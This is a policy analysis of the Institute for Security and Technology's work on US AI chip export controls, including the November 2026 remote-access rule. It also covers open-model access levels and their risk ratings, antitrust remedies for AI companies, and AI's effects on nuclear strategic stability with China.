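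The working group therefore saw location data as a way to decide which chips to inspect first, including any that stop responding. BIS cannot visit every data center that holds American chips, so a short list of suspicious ones would be useful even if it contained some errors. Several members expected the location data to become more accurate quickly if the large chip companies spent modest sums on improving it.

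Locating chips more accurately would not solve the two problems that take up most of the memo. Chinese customers can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them from their licensed location. And when the United States licenses an H200 for China, confirming that the chip is there does not show whether the Chinese army uses it. Nvidia's own software reports the country where a chip is running but cannot switch the chip off. When Tang and Tran wrote the memo, the software also appeared to work only on Blackwell chips, which excludes the H200.

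A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would require the technology on advanced chips and make exporters report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, and by September Senate Republicans had agreed to attach Cotton's version to the annual defense bill. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google objected that the requirement would strengthen a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted".

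### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. It overlaps with Tang and Tran's memo, but this is not evidence that IST influenced the rule, because Tang and Tran note that similar proposals had circulated for years.

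The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes their subsidiaries, so a Chinese company's Singapore branch counts as Chinese. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

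Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips, so BIS's limit is far below the size of the jobs that most concern it. BIS also counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing work among its connected sites.

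The rule avoids part of the loss of privacy described in the memo because its threshold applies only to customers from particular countries. A data center has to find out who owns its customers, but it does not have to examine what an American university is computing. The ownership checks may still be demanding because they cover indirect control.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer based in Singapore, of diverting chips. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Nvidia's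 chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged after 11 hours of questioning by Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang said in his defense that Nvidia had not known.

The rule does much of what the working group considered feasible for overseas data centers, by attaching conditions to the chips and requiring operators to check their customers. It also covers American providers' sites abroad, because the exemption for US companies applies only to the five-country license. It does not create separate tiers for Blackwell and older chips.

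The rule appears to leave the group's legal question open for data centers in the United States. It mentions data centers "wherever located", but its summary refers to overseas ones, and the license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out a chip that stays in Virginia does not obviously fall under any of these. The Remote Access Security Act would address such a rental directly.

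The memo also raises the question of whether the intelligence agencies are now best placed to support enforcement, since officials increasingly need current information about shipments, customers and cloud use. The rule does not settle this question either, and its origin suggests that responsibility is still shifting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, even though the bureau will have to enforce it.

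### Do the controls work?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the assumption that controlling the best chips means controlling the pace of AI. Smuggling is profitable and hard to stop. Developers also get more out of each chip through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals charged. And a country can gain more from spreading good-enough AI through its economy than from owning the best model.

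The point about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because if a better method lets a company do more with 10,000 chips, a rival with 100,000 can usually adopt it too and stay ahead. Chatham House accepts that controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Its alternative, which combines computing thresholds, limits on the use of models and checks on cloud customers, is close to what Tang and Tran discuss. The main difference is over how long any such lead can last. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing targeted restrictions with investment at home, which is consistent with IST's work on hardware finance.

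Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, wants much stricter controls. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he accused Trump of giving China the technology it needs to win the AI race and called for denying it advanced AI hardware and software. The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad.

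A full ban would be easier to enforce in one respect, because any H200 found in China would be evidence of a violation. Under the January rule, an inspector must also ask who bought the chip and for what purpose. But a ban would not by itself prevent smuggling or renting, and it would remove whatever influence American suppliers still have over Chinese buyers. Tang and Tran take a middle position. They think success depends less on denying China every chip than on "credible, sustained friction", meaning enough cost and delay to matter.

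How much friction is enough depends on what the controls are for, a question Tang and Tran raise at the end of their memo. They name four possible goals: slowing China's technological progress, keeping AI out of its military, preserving an American lead, and making China dependent on American technology. Dependence is the best argument for the January rule, but it requires large sales, which would work against slowing China down. The November rule makes more sense as a way to slow China or protect a lead, but it could push Chinese companies toward domestic chips sooner. Keeping AI out of China's military depends most on knowing who uses each chip, which is hardest to establish inside China. Tang and Tran do not choose among these goals or say how the United States would measure success at any of them.

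## Access to AI models, antitrust and international stability

Chip controls limit the hardware that Chinese companies can use to train AI models, but a company that downloads a finished model does not have to train one. IST has studied access to models since 2023. It also works on antitrust remedies for AI companies and on how AI affects the risk of war. Some of its documents in these areas discuss rivalry with China, while others do not mention China.

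### The 2023 report on access

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) asked whether foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, become more dangerous as developers share more of them. Over six months, IST surveyed and interviewed people from AI labs, think tanks and universities, and held working group meetings. IST's Applied Trust and Safety program produced the study, and the Geopolitics of Technology program does not list it among its projects.

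Brammer replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with seven levels:

- **Level 0, fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the model or see its parts.
- **Level 1, paper publication:** the developer publishes a technical description.
- **Level 2, query access:** outsiders send requests to the developer's servers and see only the answers.
- **Level 3, modular access:** the model stays on those servers, but users can also examine some of its components.
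- **Level 4, gated download:** users who register or apply can download the model.
- **Level 5, non-gated download:** anyone can download it, though the developer may hold back some parts.
- **Level 6, fully open:** anyone can download everything.

The report rates six risks at each level. A "race to the bottom" means developers neglect safety to release products sooner. "Capability overhang" means a model has abilities its developers did not foresee. "Compliance failure" means users escape legal and technical rules.

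| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
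| Models acting without human oversight | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Most ratings rise once users can download the model, because a developer can cut off someone who misuses a model on its servers but cannot recall a downloaded copy. Brammer cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. The bias rating, however, is highest at Level 2, where millions of people may rely on answers they cannot inspect, and lower where researchers can examine the model.

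The ratings are the judgment of IST and its working group, and they describe the total risk at each level. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argued that policymakers should instead ask how much risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology, but found little evidence on that question at the time. Brammer applies a similar test to technical papers, whose danger depends partly on whether readers could have learned the same things elsewhere, but not to downloadable models.

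Brammer lists state conflict as one form of malicious use, warning that AI could help "adversarial or revanchist states" overcome disadvantages in power and information. Brammer does not name these states in the text. A footnote to the passage cites an article on AI and China's authoritarian government, and in the report's history of the debate, Brammer notes that Chinese AI guidelines from July 2023 had not addressed open access. Brammer makes no argument about competition with China.

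### What IST has said since about open models

IST's follow-up report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), discusses China as one of several hostile states. It describes Chinese surveillance of the Uyghur minority and Chinese hackers who had prepared to disrupt American infrastructure, alongside Russian, Iranian and North Korean operations. Kangeter also argues that open models give a "running start" to states that cannot build advanced AI. That argument applies less to China, which has capable developers of its own.

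In March 2025, IST sent the government two sets of comments. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), addressed to the federal standards agency NIST, does not mention China. *IST Comments to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a letter to the White House science office, says that China is "too often evading" export controls. It also describes an IST task force that helps AI labs prepare defenses against theft and sabotage by foreign governments. The task force's work addresses a gap in the 2023 ratings, since a closed model is low-risk only if it isn't stolen.

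The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (July 2025) objected that the plan promoted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while also trying to protect American AI. IST warned that freely sharing increasingly powerful models with "Chinese labs and military entities" could undermine efforts to keep US capabilities from China. It compared the future risks to nuclear proliferation but accepted that current models might not yet need strict containment. It called for a national security discussion on the limits of openness but did not propose a limit itself.

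The statement covers American models reaching China but not models made there, which have since become a separate American concern. Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported that Washington was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server that runs a model, not on who made the model.

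Progress in China also affects how much the United States can gain by keeping its models closed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performed comparably on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. Keeping a model closed gives the United States only a short lead if a Chinese lab can release a comparable one five months later. The benefit would grow if the gap widened again, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in American systems.

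### Antitrust remedies

An antitrust case can have two stages. The court first decides liability, meaning whether a company broke competition law. If the company did, the court then chooses a remedy, such as breaking it up or making it share data with rivals.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, the page for one of the program's current projects, asks how courts should account for national security when they choose remedies in antitrust cases. A few private companies now develop much of the AI that matters to security, so a remedy could "inadvertently disrupt" systems the government relies on. The project does not seek to change the standards for liability. IST says it takes no position on the best structure for the AI market and does not propose that security should override economic concerns. The page does not mention China.

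Google has already told the Justice Department that having to sell its Chrome browser and limit its AI investments could harm national security. Gabrielle Tran, who works on the project, responded in Ilsley-Greene's interview that antitrust law is about competition and consumers, and that courts treat security as secondary unless it bears on competition. Tran expects more AI companies to make such security arguments.

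In a hypothetical case, a court finds that a company illegally used its dominance in cloud computing to push customers toward its own AI model. The Justice Department asks the court to separate the company's cloud business from its AI lab. The lab also runs a model for the Pentagon in the company's secure data centers.

The case for giving security weight is that the lab would lose the data centers, and perhaps the staff, that protect its model. During the separation, employees of two companies might have access to the same systems, giving foreign spies more targets. The Pentagon could lose service at a bad moment. A smaller lab might also have less money for computing power and fall behind foreign rivals. *Banning Investments in AI is a Cure Worse Than the Purported Disease* (2025), from the technology trade group CCIA, makes a similar argument about leadership in criticizing a proposal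 to stop Google from investing in competing AI companies.

On the other side, Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that long-term American leadership in AI depends on a competitive market, because competition forces established companies to improve and lets startups introduce new products. Keeping the company whole might therefore weaken the country more than a difficult separation would, and it would leave the Pentagon dependent on one supplier. The company also knows far more about its own systems than the judge does, so it could exaggerate the danger of a separation with little risk of being contradicted.

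Most of the security problems in this example come from how the separation happens. The court could require the cloud business to keep serving the Pentagon for several years, and delay moving the model until government inspectors had approved the lab's new data centers. The concern about falling behind foreign rivals, however, is an argument against any separation. That argument needs stronger evidence, since almost any large technology company could make it.

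By May 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had not published findings from the project, and the project's archive contained a blog post but no report. IST made one related recommendation elsewhere, in a March 2025 letter that asked for "carefully defined, limited exemptions from antitrust laws" so that AI labs could cooperate on security, for instance in designing secure data centers. The exemptions would cover joint work but would not protect a company that had abused its market power. One risk is that competitors who meet to discuss security could also learn about each other's costs and plans.

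### Work on AI and the risk of war

The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) work on AI began with international security. *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024) traces this work to a 2017 roundtable with leading developers and a workshop on AI's effects on society. In 2018, IST started a joint project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on the long-term risks and opportunities of AI for warfare and global stability. The project led to the February 2019 paper *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability*. The Geopolitics of Technology program lists two projects from these years, and neither description mentions China.

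The work on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. In January 2019, IST and two partners, the Nautilus Institute and a Stanford University project, held a meeting on modernizing these systems. With support from the State Department, IST then proposed confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to make their intentions clearer and reduce the chance of miscalculation. The proposals, published in 2023, included promises to limit AI in certain weapons, shared standards for responsible use, and more lines of communication. In 2024, IST began another NC3 project, funded by Longview Philanthropy.

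The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has proposed a crisis communications system called CATALINK, whose purpose it describes as "preventing the onset or escalation of conflict by building a resilient global communications system". If a radar wrongly showed a missile launch, for example, leaders could use such a system to ask each other what had happened before responding. IST's short descriptions of CATALINK and the NC3 work do not mention China.

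The program lists neither of these efforts among its projects. They cover the same subject as another former pillar, Innovation and Catastrophic Risk, and IST's website now places both under the Perry-Shultz Center.

### Whether seeking advantage conflicts with stability

IST's March 2025 letter to the White House combines the two aims under the heading "Press the multi-domain advantage". Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first, even in a crisis. IST argues that in the age of AI, stability will come only from using AI in every domain, including cyberspace and efforts to influence how people think. This would give the United States options for "an overwhelming response" if an adversary crossed certain thresholds. The letter elsewhere treats China as a competitor that the United States must keep from obtaining advanced chips, but this passage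 does not name China.

The best argument that the aims are compatible starts with deterrence. If China expects to lose a war, it has less reason to start one, and chip controls may help preserve that expectation by slowing its military modernization. An American lead could also give US developers time to test systems before deploying them. Neither the controls nor the lead prevents the two governments from talking. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while both were still building nuclear weapons, because each wanted to avoid an accidental war.

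China also has its own reasons to cooperate. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers that worry American researchers. That September, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, while it was still restricting chip exports.

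The opposing argument is that measures meant to deter China could look like preparations to attack it. Chinese commanders might fear that American AI could find their missile launchers or disable their communications before they could retaliate. They could respond by keeping more weapons ready to fire or by automating part of the decision to launch. Either step would make an accidental war more likely, and IST tries to limit such automation through its confidence-building work. Chinese leaders who expected American controls to leave their country permanently weaker might also prefer to fight sooner.

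IST wants American labs to protect their models from foreign governments, but confidence-building measures work by giving a rival information it can trust. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to believe the other's promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions if it could not check any part of that promise. Some measures avoid this problem. A hotline does not require either side to reveal how its weapons work, and officials can report an accident without handing over the model that caused it.

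The case for compatibility is therefore strongest for crisis communication and controls on specific military uses of chips. It is much weaker for an American advantage in every domain, because such an advantage could include the ability to threaten China's nuclear forces. In its letter, IST cites its earlier work on confidence-building measures but does not say which uses of AI the United States should give up in exchange for Chinese restraint.
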